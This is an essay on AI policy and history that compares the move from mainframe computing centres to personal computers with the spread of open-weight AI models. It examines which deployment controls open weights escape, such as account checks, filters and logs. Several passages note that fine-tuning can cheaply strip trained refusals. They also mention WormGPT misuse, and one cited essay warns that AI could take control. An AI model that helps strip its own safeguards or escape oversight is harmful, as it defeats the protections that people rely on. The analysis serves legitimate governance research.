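# From mainframe operators to personal computers: a precedent for open-weight AI models and the loss of deployment-level controls

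## The comparison: computer operators, hosted AI and open weights

A mainframe is a large central computer that many people share. In the 1950s and 1960s these machines were scarce and expensive, and most people who needed one gave their work to an operator, a member of the computing staff who loaded and ran jobs and returned the results. Many computing centres ran as a closed shop, where only staff could touch the machine. From the mid-1970s cheap personal computers let people do some of that work themselves, without going through the staff or following whatever rules they applied.

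Most people now use large AI models through an intermediary too. A model consists of weights, which are numbers set by training. They determine how it turns a prompt into a response, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Open-Access AI* (2024). Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other programs use the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its training data and code are not public. People who download the weights can use the model without going through the provider, much as people with personal computers could work without an operator. How far this comparison holds matters for policy because many of the measures companies use against harmful requests work only when users go through the provider.

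### One request in four settings

Suppose an analyst at an insurance company wants to know which repair shops send in unusually high bills.

In 1965 an analyst writes a program, punches it onto cards and hands the deck over a counter with an account number. An operator runs the job when its turn comes and sends back a printout, perhaps the next day. The staff can refuse the job, or stop it if it runs too long. They also record whose job it was and how much machine time it took. Because the analyst cannot alter that record, it serves as an audit trail.

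By 1985 the same analyst may have a personal computer on the desk. If last year's bills are on a floppy disk, the analyst can load a spreadsheet and have the answer before lunch without telling anyone. A personal computer used without a connection to a host or network is a stand-alone computer. But the bills may be only on the company's host computer, a central, shared machine that holds data and programs and that users reach from terminals or other computers. The analyst then needs a password for the host, so the computing centre still has some control over access.

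With a hosted model in 2026, the analyst signs in to an app, uploads the bills and types the question in plain English. Out of the analyst's sight, the provider's software checks the account and adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that sets the model's tone and limits. Filters screen the request before it reaches the model and may also screen the answer. The provider's systems also keep usage logs. This sequence follows the account of an AI system's parts in *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma. The provider can refuse the request, close the account or withdraw the model, and a government can order it to do so. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two of its models offline, as Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) recounts.

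With an open-weight model, the analyst downloads a file and runs it on a machine in the office. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of AI assistants on personal devices, gives prices from $1,999 to $8,900 for machines that can run models with about 120 billion weights. The analyst does not have to pass an account check, and there is no filter or outside log unless the analyst installs one. The bills never leave the building, which is an advantage for an insurer. Nobel and colleagues note that once weights are public, developers cannot enforce safeguards on later users, patch the copies in circulation or prevent harmful uses.

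Hardware requirements can bring back an intermediary between the user and the model. Stanford HAI puts Kimi K3, one of the two strongest open-weight models as of August 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, that is 1.4 terabytes, about eleven times the 128 gigabytes of memory in the $1,999 machine. An analyst who wants to use that model will probably rent computers from a cloud company, which has its own accounts, contracts and records. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, argues more generally that access depends on practical matters such as the computing needed to serve the weights, as well as on whether a developer has released them.

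A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Account checks, filters, logs and bans are deployment-level controls, which work only while requests pass through the provider. Developers also train models to decline certain requests, and every copy of a model keeps this training because it is in the weights. But fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can undo it at a small fraction of the original training cost. In 2024, Nobel and colleagues put the price of dismantling such guardrails at under $200. *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (Raffel, 2025) argues for moving from the big providers to local open-weight models. Raffel's greater worry about these models is still malicious use, since a local user faces no provider's filter and can fine-tune at will. He doubts that anyone can make a model entirely robust, and would settle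 for making misuse too expensive to be worthwhile.

### Six places where a control can act

The analyst's four experiences involve six points at which somebody can stop, limit, watch or punish a use of a computer or a model. Most of the AI examples below draw on the inventory in Nobel and colleagues.

| Where the control acts | Computing example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the machine or model | A mainframe's price, which few buyers except institutions could pay | Export controls on AI chips |
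| Admitting the request | The account number a job needed before staff would run it | A hosted provider's account and identity check |
| Limiting what runs | A time limit after which the operator stopped the job | A filter that blocks a prompt or an answer |
| Recording use | A computing centre's log of jobs and machine time | A hosted provider's usage log |
| Guarding data and services held elsewhere | A password on files in a host computer | A login that a bank requires of any program, including one driven by a model |
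| Punishing the act by law | The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which covers certain break-ins | A fraud charge against someone who sends phishing emails that a model wrote |

Admitting users, setting limits and keeping records require someone between the user and the machine. Operators did this work in a closed shop and hosted providers do it now, so these controls are most at risk when people get their own machines or weights. A bank's login and a fraud statute are less at risk because neither depends on where the computing happened. Nobel and colleagues report that cybercriminals have used WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J, to write malware and phishing emails. No provider could block those requests, but a recipient's mail system could still reject the emails and a prosecutor could still charge the sender.

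Trained refusals and licences are harder to classify. A trained refusal limits what runs, but it works without a provider between the user and the model. The early personal computer had no close equivalent, since nobody shipped one with the computing centre's rules built into the processor. Meta's licence for the Llama weights requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. This is a control on getting the model, but it depends on legal enforcement, and a user who breaks the terms still has the same file.

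### Who has drawn the comparison, and what they infer

The best-known version of this comparison is probably that of Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla. In a 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he likened the current state of large language models to computing in the 1960s. Running the models is expensive, so they sit in central data centres, and users connect over a network from machines that do little of the work. One user can't keep such a computer busy, so it is more economical to share it among many people, as the time-sharing systems of the 1960s did. Karpathy said a personal computing revolution for AI "hasn't happened yet" because it does not make economic sense, but he saw an early sign of one in the Mac mini, a small desktop computer. Answering one user at a time depends mainly on how fast a machine can move data through its memory, which small machines do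 rather well.

Karpathy also noted that governments and large organisations had the first computers and used them for work such as ballistics, while language models went to consumers almost at once, and people ask them things like how to boil an egg. This difference matters more for the comparison than he suggested. The personal computer gave computing to people who had none and freed existing users from the computer centre's rules, and the two effects are hard to separate in the historical record. Hosted AI had already reached a vast public before anyone could run a strong model at home, so published weights mostly change the terms of use and have much less effect on the number of users.

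Michael Ahn, a professor of public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, predicts that AI will follow a path like the one from mainframes to personal computers. Today's AI resembles the mainframe phase, he writes in *How AI’s future will echo the rise of the PC* (2026), and technologies that begin in central institutions often spread outward. He expects companies to keep training large core models centrally, while personal devices adapt them to their owners by fine-tuning and by drawing on local files. He expects this to improve privacy, reduce dependence on a few suppliers and increase variety among models. Variety matters in finance, he argues, because if every investment firm used the same best model, a single blind spot could move the whole market at once.

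Ahn's account of governance is almost entirely about benefits. He does not discuss misuse, or what happens to the checks a provider used to run. The privacy he welcomes also removes the audit trail, because a request that stays on the device leaves no record with the provider, whether it concerns a medical worry or a phishing campaign.

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) argues that computing moved to personal computers when these could meet users' needs within the power a personal device can draw, without having to outperform mainframes. The paper looked for the same threshold in AI by running about a million single questions through more than twenty small models that fit on personal machines. The models could handle 88.7% of them. That figure is generous because it credits each question to whichever local model did best on it. The strongest single model,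 GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 71.4% across the four sets of questions. For chat, moreover, the models' answers were compared with those of a larger model that was itself open-weight. The trend is harder to dismiss. The study found that coverage rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025, and its newest models date from October 2025.

*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, makes the same comparison but forecasts nearly the opposite. The hobbyists behind the Apple II wanted small, cheap machines to replace the giant ones, and they got them. But AI systems become more capable with more computing, data and power, so they are growing larger and moving into ever bigger data centres. The essay warns that a few owners, or the AI itself, could end up in control, and calls for law and institutions to prevent it.

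These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the strongest models can stay in data centres while models with last year's abilities run on personal computers. The loss of controls matters mainly if those local models are capable enough to do serious harm, and a forecast about where the best model will run does not settle that. The spread to personal computers may also be temporary. According to O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI*, every wave of computing from mainframes to the internet began with scattered innovation, and then the winner gradually closed its products to protect its position. On that view, the weights matter less than the layers around them, such as the protocols and tools that connect a model to data.

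### The objection that "open" and "closed" are too coarse

Much of the industry prefers to compare open weights to the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose programmers published their code for others to study and improve. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, makes this comparison. Nobel and colleagues reject it, for reasons that are also relevant to the mainframe comparison.

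They argue that source code largely determined what a traditional program did, so a program was open if its code was published. No single part of an AI system plays that role. They count eight parts: computing hardware (with the electricity to run it), data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application that users see, and human labour. Each can be more or less open independently of the others. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models closed but publishes their system prompts, while Meta releases Llama's weights but withholds the training data. It is hard to say which is "more open" without knowing what the openness is for. Different parties also hold the parts. A few firms design and make the chips, publishers and platforms own much of the data, and cloud companies rent out the machines. They warn that treating AI systems as either open or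 closed makes an outright ban on open release look like a natural option, which it never was for open-source software.

The objection is right about AI systems, but it has less force on the narrower question of whether a user can escape a provider's controls. A user who wants to avoid the account check and the filter needs the weights, software to run them and enough hardware, but not the training data or the developer's staff. For deployment-level controls, what matters is whether the user can run the model. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, wants far more than weights released, but Stanford HAI quotes him as saying that open weights answer the question "Can I run this?"

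The objection does hold against the idea of a single gatekeeper. A computing centre controlled the machine, the queue, the log and often the data, so a user who left it escaped several controls at once. In AI, those controls may be divided among a chip maker, a cloud company, a model developer and a bank. Publishing the weights removes the developer's controls but may leave the others in place.

The six controls need to be compared one at a time, because whether open weights repeat the history of the personal computer is too broad a question for evidence to answer. The first question is which controls ordinary users could avoid once computers left the computing centre, which still applied, and which somebody rebuilt elsewhere. The second is whether the same causes operate when weights leave the provider. The evidence includes computing centres' rules, audits and court cases for the computers,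 and tests of fine-tuned copies, hardware prices and records of enforcement for the models.

Two differences could weaken the inference from computer operators to open-weight models, even where the outcomes match. First, operators' checks largely rationed an expensive machine. Such checks may fade when machines become cheap, but that is little evidence about what happens to a filter meant to prevent harm. Second, the buyer of a personal computer got a much weaker machine than the mainframe, whereas someone who downloads weights gets an exact copy of the model the developer released.

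## 1950s to mid-1970s: how computing centres decided whose work ran

The first users of electronic computers often ran the machines themselves. A scientist would sign up for an hour, sit at the console and load a program. The expensive machine stood idle whenever the scientist stopped to think. In the late 1950s, according to Fourmilab's short history *Second generation*, centres gave the console to a specialist operator, who ran other people's jobs one after another in what was called batch processing. Awad's *Cartoon diagram of a typical mainframe job* (1968) shows the steps, and the Computer History Museum describes the practice in its caption as typical from the 1950s until well into the 1970s.

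Accounts of how these centres handled jobs help show whether operators only rationed machine time or also judged what the jobs were for.

### A job from the counter to the printout

*Programming with Punched Cards* (Fisk, 2005) describes running a job at IBM in about 1973. Fisk, an engineer who had never programmed, wrote his program by hand on coding sheets, one instruction to a line, and a keypunch operator punched each line onto a card by the next day. Only a few programmers could enter the computer room. Fisk left his cards and a completed request form on a counter, behind the jobs already waiting there.

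When Fisk's turn came, the operator put his deck into a card reader and started the run from a typewriter wired to the computer. Fisk had already gone home, and the next morning he found his deck on the "out" side of the counter, with a printout that had his name across the first page in three-inch letters. The run had failed because one card was missing a comma. Later he learned to punch his own corrections, and could then get four or five runs a day instead of two or three.

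Many centres also required a job card at the front of the deck. Van Vleck (2025), who was a student and system programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalls in *The IBM 7094 and CTSS* that users there gave a problem number and a programmer number. A card from Carnegie Tech, which *A Collection of Job Cards* dates to the mid-1960s, has a blank for the user to write in a time limit. Some systems of that period could not enforce a limit, so the operator needed to know it, but on MIT's IBM 7094 a small monitoring program went into memory with each job and stopped the job if it ran past its estimated time.

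The price of the machines explains most of this procedure. Van Vleck writes that a 7094 cost about $3.5 million, which is about $80 an hour over five years of running day and night, not counting staff, power or repairs. MIT paid less because IBM donated or discounted its machines. In 1965 a new programmer on MIT's research staff earned $550 a month, according to a memoir on Multicians, a website by veterans of a later MIT system. Seven hours of machine time therefore cost about as much as a month of the programmer's salary, so it made economic sense to let the programmer wait.

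*Lund v. Commonwealth* (Anson, 1977), a Virginia Supreme Court opinion in a criminal case, records the sums that one centre charged for computer use. In 1974, Virginia Polytechnic Institute caught Charles Lund, a doctoral student in statistics, using other people's computer accounts. The centre's director put the unauthorised spending from those accounts at $5,065. From the cards and printouts in Lund's apartment, he estimated that the total might be as high as $26,384.16. These were bookkeeping sums. The university leased the computer from IBM and gave its departments credits to spend on it, so no money changed hands inside the university.

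### What the staff checked

Surviving accounts show some of the reasons operators turned work away. One operator refused Fisk's cards because, after several weeks of use, they were too worn for the reader, and Fisk had to get them copied. A centre might also insist on a particular kind of job card, though some asked for very little. A University of Iowa job card in the same collection has only the word "JOB" punched in it. Its green colour helped operators see where one person's deck ended and the next began.

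Budgets limited access more strictly. At Virginia Polytechnic, the staff would not run a deck without an account number and the number of a locked box for the printout. To get both numbers, a user needed a department head to fill in a form setting aside funds for them by name. Each department received a monthly statement of spending from its accounts.

Computing centres combined rules on run time with rules on priority. *Batch Systems*, a set of University of Auckland teaching notes, reproduces the rules that the university's centre issued in 1979. Although that date is late for this period, the centre was still running batch jobs from cards, and its rules are unusually exact. Users chose one of four main queues, and the system ended any job that went over its queue's limits.

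| Queue | Most processor time | Most printed lines | Normal wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, for short tests | 20 seconds | 500 | Half an hour |
| 2, for fairly short jobs | 120 seconds | 1,200 | One hour |
| 1, for most other jobs | 1,200 seconds | 2,400 | Overnight |
| 4, for heavy jobs | 2,000 seconds | 3,600 | 48 hours or longer |

Each user could have at most two jobs at a time in each of queues 1, 2 and 3. The centre warned users that splitting a large job into small ones to get a faster queue would be self-defeating, which suggests that people had been doing it. Staff could move a job to a slower queue, but the reason they gave was the job's effect on the system.

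Priority could also depend on who was asking rather than on the worth of the job. In the early 1960s MIT had its IBM machine for one eight-hour shift a day, other New England colleges shared the second shift, and IBM kept the third. IBM's president raced yachts, and the centre kept a card deck that calculated the boats' handicaps. Van Vleck writes that operators had instructions to interrupt any other job as soon as someone asked for the yacht deck. In a milder case, Fisk asked for his job to be run again because he was convinced the computer had made a mistake the first time. The operator asked whether he was sure, then took another person's cards out of the reader and put Fisk's in.

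None of these accounts describes an operator refusing a job because of its purpose. That alone would be weak evidence, since most users had nothing to hide. Two of the cases are stronger evidence, because asking about purpose or identity would have exposed a misuse.

In the first case, Lund's decks carried valid account numbers, so the staff ran them and put the printouts in boxes he had keys to. He was discovered only because departments complained about charges they did not recognise.

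*The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011), a collection of memories of an early MIT system, describes how Allan Scherr, then a doctoral student, obtained other people's passwords. Users could have a file printed by handing in a card with an account number and a file name. The passwords were in a file called UACCNT.SECRET, under the system programmers' account. Scherr submitted a card for that file late one Friday night. Nobody stopped the request despite the file's name, and he collected the printout early on Saturday.

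People judged the purpose of the work before it reached the operator. A department head at Virginia Polytechnic decided whose work deserved funds. Four faculty members testified that Lund would have got computer time, or probably would have, if anyone had asked for it properly. His adviser had forgotten to arrange it. In defence work, an official had to certify that a person needed particular secret information for an assigned task. These decisions covered a person or a project, and the operator could then go by the number on the card.

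Computing centres offer a close precedent for the account checks at hosted AI providers, but not for filters that read each request. The evidence comes from universities and one IBM laboratory. Banks or weapons laboratories may have watched their jobs more closely, and staff who quietly refused a job at the counter would have left little record of it.

Computing centres treated machine time as worth protecting before the law did. A trial judge had convicted Lund of grand larceny and given him a suspended two-year sentence, but Virginia's supreme court reversed the conviction because larceny in the state meant carrying off an object, and computer time is not an object. The printouts were objects, but the centre's director had valued them as scrap paper. In 1978 the state's legislature made computer time and services property by statute (Virginia CLE, *Virginia Business Torts*, 2019).

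### What an operator could not see in a deck

Even a suspicious operator would have learned little from the cards. The keypunch printed readable text along the top of a card only if someone switched that function on, and Fisk's first deck came back without any, though another machine could add it. The computer usually ran a second deck, which a program called a compiler punched in binary code after reading the cards Fisk had written. Some of the binary cards had so many holes that they looked like lace. When Fisk asked a colleague how to read them, the colleague told him not to bother, since the code was meant for computers.

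Even reading every instruction would not have reliably shown staff what a program would do or what it was for. The Auckland notes explain that a centre had to ask users how much time and memory their jobs would take because someone who inspects a program cannot be sure which of its instructions will run, or how many times. Its purpose is even harder to determine by inspection. A program that sorts names by street looks the same whether the names belong to magazine subscribers or to people someone plans to rob.

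A provider of a hosted model can tell far more about a request than an operator could tell about a job from a deck of binary cards, because users write in ordinary language and often explain what they want and why. A filter can still misjudge a request or miss a disguised one.

### Time-sharing moves the checks into software

Batch processing used the computer efficiently but frustrated its users. MIT professors who had worked directly with smaller computers wanted to do so again, and in January 1959 one of them, John McCarthy, proposed time-sharing in a memo. Many people would sit at terminals connected to one computer, which would work for each in turn so quickly that the pauses hardly mattered. Fernando Corbató, Robert Daley and Marjorie Merwin built the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) and first demonstrated it in November 1961. MIT users got regular service in the summer of 1963,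 and the system could handle about thirty people at once.

Batch processing gave each job the whole 7094, but time-sharing kept several people's programs in progress together. No operator could intervene between them many times a minute, so the computer had to keep them apart. IBM altered the hardware to make this possible, and added a second bank of memory to MIT's machines. One bank held the supervisor, the program that managed everything else, and the other held users' programs. While a user's program ran, the processor would not carry out certain instructions in it, including any that read from or wrote to a disk or tape.

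A program that needed to save a file could not write to the disk itself, so it deliberately executed a forbidden instruction, along with the name of the service it wanted. The processor then "trapped", meaning that it left the user's program and took its next instruction from the supervisor's bank. The supervisor looked up the service and wrote the file. Programs could reach the disk only in this way, so the supervisor controlled access to it. Another addition, the memory boundary register, limited how much of the users' bank a program could reach. A timer interrupted programs at intervals so that the supervisor could take back the machine from one that did not stop. Modern processors still separate ordinary programs from the operating system in much the same way.

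CTSS also took over the counter's other work. Users logged in with a name and password, and Richard Mills, who helped run the project, believed no earlier system had used that method. Each user had a separate file directory and an allotment of processor time, which for Scherr was about four hours a semester. The login program gave priority to groups such as the School of Science by reserving places for them. When the system had been overloaded for a while, it picked the unprotected user who had been logged in longest, gave that person three minutes to save any work, and then logged them out. "People hated that," Van Vleck recalls in the collection. The system also kept a record by printing a line in the machine room for each login.

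Users got around several of these controls. Scherr needed far more than four hours for his simulations. He had permission to put measuring code into the operating system, and he added an instruction that reset his recorded usage to zero whenever he liked. Only when the staff removed his code and withdrew his permission did he seek the password file, using the old counter service to get past the software quota. He also showed two fellow researchers the trick. Daley nearly caught one of them when the printer showed a login by someone Daley knew was away. The printout was an audit trail in the strict sense, because a person at a terminal could not alter what had been printed in another room.

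Software could also let one mistake affect every user. In 1966 an administrator accidentally swapped the password file with the message of the day, and everyone who logged in saw everyone's password. A similar slip at a counter might have exposed only one person's printout. A user named Bill Mathews noticed and limited the damage by deliberately crashing the computer. He used a known flaw, an instruction that sent the processor into a loop that even the timer could not interrupt.

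MIT built its next system, Multics, with Bell Laboratories and General Electric. It was running by 1969 and extended the protections. Each stored file had a list of the people who could read, change or run it. Multics also replaced CTSS's two levels of privilege with nested rings of programs. A program in an inner ring could reach more of the system than one in an outer ring, so a program could have some special powers without having them all. But only about 65 Multics systems were installed, and most computer customers had much weaker protection.

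### The 1970 report on shared systems

The US Defense Department was buying time-sharing systems, and some of their users would work with secrets, so in 1967 it set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), describes isolation as the traditional safeguard. An organisation put the entire computer in a guarded place and controlled who went in. This suited batch processing, because staff could clear the machine between jobs and lock the tapes away. But isolation could not protect a system whose terminals were in several cities.

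According to the report, the more users could do at the terminal, the harder they were to control. People who could only run fixed queries were the easiest to contain. Those who wrote programs in a restricted language were harder, and those with full programming powers were the hardest, because they could create tools the designers had never considered. The task force wanted each system to record users' activities so that a security supervisor could monitor them. It also wanted systems to test their own safeguards by attempting illegal operations.

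In the report, the task force acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to solve some security problems. Operating systems were too large to test under every condition, and programmers sometimes left hidden entrances, or "trap-doors", to make later changes easier. The task force thought it unwise for the time being to let people cleared for secrets share a machine with people who had no clearance and used unprotected lines. For some sites, it said, the cheapest solution might be to return to isolation, with one computer for secret work and another for everything else.

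The department kept the report classified as Confidential until October 1975, and few people in industry or the civil agencies saw it before then. Some of its ideas circulated anyway. Weissman's *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System* described passwords that worked only once, audit trails, and files that automatically took their level of secrecy from the files used to make them. Ware's *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (1970) publicly recommended safeguards for commercial collections of personal records, including encrypted lines and software that monitored access to files. Ware thought government regulation might also be needed, because the firms that held such records had no trade body to police them.

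Designers therefore knew how to build most of these protections years before the first personal computers went on sale without them. The protections guarded stored information, other users and the machine itself. They did not restrict what people computed, so someone with a valid password could run any calculation that fitted within the quota.

### Dartmouth's open door

A centre could let people use a scarce computer without making them justify their work. At Dartmouth College, the mathematicians John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz opened a time-sharing system in 1964 and wrote a simple programming language for it, BASIC. Any student could use a terminal without paying or explaining what the work was for. Kemeny compared this to a library with open shelves, where readers take books without asking a librarian. Students played games as well as doing coursework, and the college accepted the games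 as part of learning to use a computer.

Dartmouth's computer was smaller than MIT's 7094, and its time was also scarce. Kemeny and Kurtz still rationed that time but dropped the need for permission. The college gave users numbers, and the system divided the processor's time in slices of seconds among whoever had logged in. A student might wait for a terminal or a slow answer, but nobody first had to persuade a department head to open an account.

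Their technical choices probably made this easier. Most students wrote in BASIC, and by the task force's reasoning a user limited to a restricted language is much easier to contain than one with full control of the machine. Dartmouth's purpose was also teaching, while a company that ran its payroll on the same computer would have had good reasons to give users less freedom. Within those limits, a centre could choose how tightly to control access.

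### Minicomputers and the first way around the centre

Students at Dartmouth still depended on a central computer and the college's policy for it. Minicomputers, small enough for one room and cheap enough for one department, let people work without the centre. In 1965 Digital Equipment Corporation began selling its PDP-8 for about $18,000, roughly 1/200 the price of a 7094. A laboratory could buy one with a research grant and let its own members run it. They did not need an account at the centre, and their work did not appear on its bills.

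MIT had seen an early version of this with a larger machine, a PDP-1 that the same company gave it in 1961. Walden and Van Vleck report that Jack Dennis, a professor there, had a time-sharing system running on it by May 1963. Peter Denning, one of his graduate students, first used a computer interactively in Dennis's laboratory, before he had used CTSS. Across town, the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman used PDP-1s to provide time-sharing to Massachusetts General Hospital. Later in the decade, MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory declined to use Multics and wrote its own system for a PDP-6, which was bigger than a minicomputer but under the laboratory's control. It named the system the Incompatible Time-sharing System and ran it for years without passwords.

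A department that bought its own computer was no longer subject to the computing centre's queue, budget and logs, but its members could still face restrictions. Someone still decided who could use the machine, and a shared minicomputer could have passwords and quotas, as a mainframe could. The person in charge was now a colleague in the department, who knew the work and had less reason to charge for each minute of use.

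A computing centre could apply looser rules to its cheaper machines. MIT's Computation Center had an IBM 1401, a smaller computer that prepared tapes for the 7094 and printed its results. According to the Multicians memoir, the 1401 was often idle, and the staff let people use it free of charge. The author's group ran simple analyses on it before sending larger jobs to the 7094. This is only one case, but the two machines had the same owner, so they were probably treated differently because of their cost and how busy they were.

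Institutions tried to regain some of this control. In 1967 MIT's president made Mills director of information processing, to coordinate all computing on campus. Mills later said that all facilities "either reported directly to, or were closely coordinated by" his office. In practice, he gave operating support to the research computers at Project MAC, the laboratory building Multics, but had little else to do with them. Companies would have the same difficulty coordinating computing, on a larger scale, once their employees could buy their own computers.

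### What would have stopped the known cases of misuse

By the late 1970s researchers had enough recorded cases to study which controls would have helped. The National Bureau of Standards' *An Analysis of Computer Security Safeguards* (1978) drew mainly on the Stanford Research Institute's file of real incidents, most of which Donn Parker maintained. Brian Ruder and J.D. Madden sorted the cases into 17 categories by what the person had attacked and what they had done to it, then worked out which measures would have prevented or revealed each misuse. They listed 88 safeguards, 56 for prevention and 32 for detection, and scored how well each would have worked.

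The systems that people misused most included payroll, accounts, welfare payments, programs that issued certificates such as licences and shares, and the operating system itself. Judging by this list, the usual victim was the organisation that owned the computer or paid out money through it. Much of the concern about AI, by contrast, is about harm to people who have no connection with the provider.

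None of the 88 safeguards was a review of the purpose of a user's computing job. Auditors' checks on the design of an organisation's programs ranked highest for prevention, followed by testing those programs, a policy for departing employees, passwords, and control over who could enter the data centre. Surveillance of the operations area ranked highest for detection, followed by logs of users' commands and of access to sensitive files. The best way to detect theft of computer services was a system that billed departments for their use, which is how Virginia Polytechnic found out about Lund.

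These rankings are rough. Many case files had little technical detail, so Ruder and Madden relied on judgement. They counted each case only under the first misuse it described, and in the overall lists they treated all 17 categories as equally important, which they admitted was unlikely to be true anywhere. Broad measures also scored better than narrow ones. They wrote that if they had listed one general audit instead of 15 specific kinds, it would almost certainly have come first for detection. Fire detection came sixth among the measures against deliberate misuse, ahead of controls on the computer's input and output. The file contained only misuse that somebody had noticed, which probably made the methods that had caught people look more effective than they were.

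The study is more useful for showing that its safeguards were designed for a shared computer in a monitored room. Of the eight best measures for detection, two were surveillance and alarms for the computer area, and three were logs of what users and operators did on a shared system. Someone working alone on a personal computer at home would have no machine room to monitor and could erase any log on the disk.

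## 1975 to 1985: employees bring in computers that no centre controls

Even before they had their own computers, some office workers ran programs on the centre's machine without going through the computing staff. By the 1970s some large companies offered time-sharing to accountants, planners and other staff, who could write small programs at a terminal or run ones a colleague had written. The professional programmers, in what most companies called the data-processing department, kept working on the big systems for payroll, orders and accounts.

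*The Management of End User Computing* (Rockart and Flannery, 1981) describes one such company, a multi-billion-dollar maker of information-processing products, under the false name APEX. Rockart and Flannery interviewed about thirty users there in confidence. They began each interview with an open conversation about the person's computing, then asked about any issue on their list that had not come up. APEX was the first case they finished of seven, all companies where staff already did a lot of their own computing. The study is therefore good evidence of why people stopped going to the professional programmers, but poor evidence of how many companies had the problem.

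### Going around the programmers at APEX

More than 3,000 people used APEX's internal time-sharing system, and they spent well over $10 million a year on it. Use grew by almost 25% a year for five years, while the total data-processing budget grew by 10% a year. Departments throughout the company were overspending, although managers had assumed that each department's budget would hold spending down.

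Users complained most about the wait for a professional programmer, who would write in COBOL, a language for business records. An employee who wrote in APL, a terse language suited to quick calculations, told Rockart and Flannery that users waited at least eight months before the COBOL staff began on a request. The employee added that design and programming might then take years, and by the end the user would probably need something else. The eight-month figure is one person's estimate, from someone who offered an alternative to COBOL. But all the users interviewed gave the department's slowness as a reason for turning to time-sharing. Time-sharing also let them start a job from a terminal whenever they wanted, without joining the batch queue.

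A hiring rule probably made the waits longer. APEX tightly limited the number of professional programmers. Because the limit applied only to that job title, other departments could hire programming help from outside or retrain their own people, who appeared on the organisation chart as financial analysts or market researchers. Several of them estimated that they spent over 80% of their time writing programs.

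Most users never wrote a program. Rockart and Flannery estimated that 70% to 80% of them chose from menus in systems that others had built, often a few self-taught programmers in the same department. One group of four in corporate planning built models for financial analysts across the company. These programmers did not consider themselves computer professionals and seldom documented their work. APEX had standards for APL programs, but applied them only to systems "critical to the business" and let users decide whether theirs qualified. One undocumented program turned the company's plan into regional sales targets, which other systems used to calculate salesmen's bonuses.

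All of this happened on a machine that the centre still owned. The centre could count its users and charge their departments for what they ran, but it no longer had a say in which programs people wrote or how carefully they tested them. It had held that power largely because few people outside the centre could write programs, and passwords and quotas did not restore it.

None of the reasons Rockart and Flannery list involved a use the department had forbidden. People wanted quicker answers, and as a side effect the department no longer reviewed their programs. Likewise, an insurer that downloads a model's weights for privacy can lose the provider's filters even if it never objected to them.

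### From hobby kits to office spreadsheets

The first microcomputers, built around a processor on a single chip, were of little use to an accountant. MITS, a small company in New Mexico, began selling the Altair 8800 in 1975 as a kit for about $400. The buyer soldered it together and entered programs by flipping switches on the front, because the machine came without a keyboard or screen. The Apple II went on sale in 1977 at $1,298 with 4 kilobytes of memory. It came assembled, had a keyboard and could use a television as its display.

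VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for a personal computer, gave offices a reason to buy one. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released it for the Apple II in 1979, at about $100. Users typed numbers and formulas into a grid of cells, and when they changed a number, the program recalculated every cell that depended on it. A planner could see at once what would happen to profits if wages rose by 5%. At APEX, most people who wanted a model of that kind had needed help from someone who knew APL. With VisiCalc they could build a simple one themselves, though they usually had to type in the figures from a printout.

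IBM introduced its Personal Computer in August 1981. The cheapest version cost $1,565 and had no disk drive or screen. The National Research Council's *Managing Microcomputers in Large Organizations* (1985), a collection of papers from a forum of executives in late 1983, dates the machines' arrival in business to Christmas 1981. According to its preface, most people in information management had expected microcomputers for years, but many were still surprised.

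The Butler Cox Foundation, a British research service for large organisations, followed the change in Europe. *End-User Computing* (1982), which draws on interviews in five countries, describes microcomputers as hobbyists' toys that businesses were increasingly installing as tools. Few of the organisations surveyed had a clear policy for buying or using them. The Butler Cox Foundation (1984) later reported that many firms had switched from the Apple and VisiCalc to the IBM machine and a newer spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3. The users, who tended to be professionals and junior or middle managers, were generally driving the change themselves.

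American businesses of every size were buying personal computers. A Dun & Bradstreet survey of 5,000 companies, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *PC use by U.S. business is surging, a survey said* (1985), found them in 71.8% of firms with 500 to 999 employees, up from 44.5% two years earlier. Among firms with fewer than 20 workers, the share rose from under 15% to nearly 25%. Few firms that small can have had a computing centre. A personal computer was probably their first computer, so their purchases are evidence of wider access rather than lost control.

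Even in large organisations, most people who worked at a screen still depended on a shared machine. *Managing Microcomputers and End-User Computing*, Sisson's chapter in the National Research Council volume, reports 2.4 million microcomputers in the United States and 8.3 million terminals.

### A purchase small enough to need no one's permission

An office needed more than the cheapest model. In *From PC's to Managerial Workstations*, a study of financial firms, Laudon (1985) put the price of a complete installation with software at about $5,000. That was roughly 1/700 of the price of the IBM 7094 that MIT had used twenty years before. It was also not much more than APEX's staff had been spending on time-sharing each year, at least about $3,300 per user.

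Omand, who ran information systems at General Motors, wrote in *A Perspective for the Chief Executive Officer* that many users could now approve the purchase of a computer at that price on their own authority. He added that sellers had noticed and were bypassing the data-processing department to sell directly to users. A mainframe cost millions of dollars, so senior managers and computing staff examined the choice, whereas a department head could buy a microcomputer much like other office equipment. Omand did not say how much a manager at General Motors could spend without further approval.

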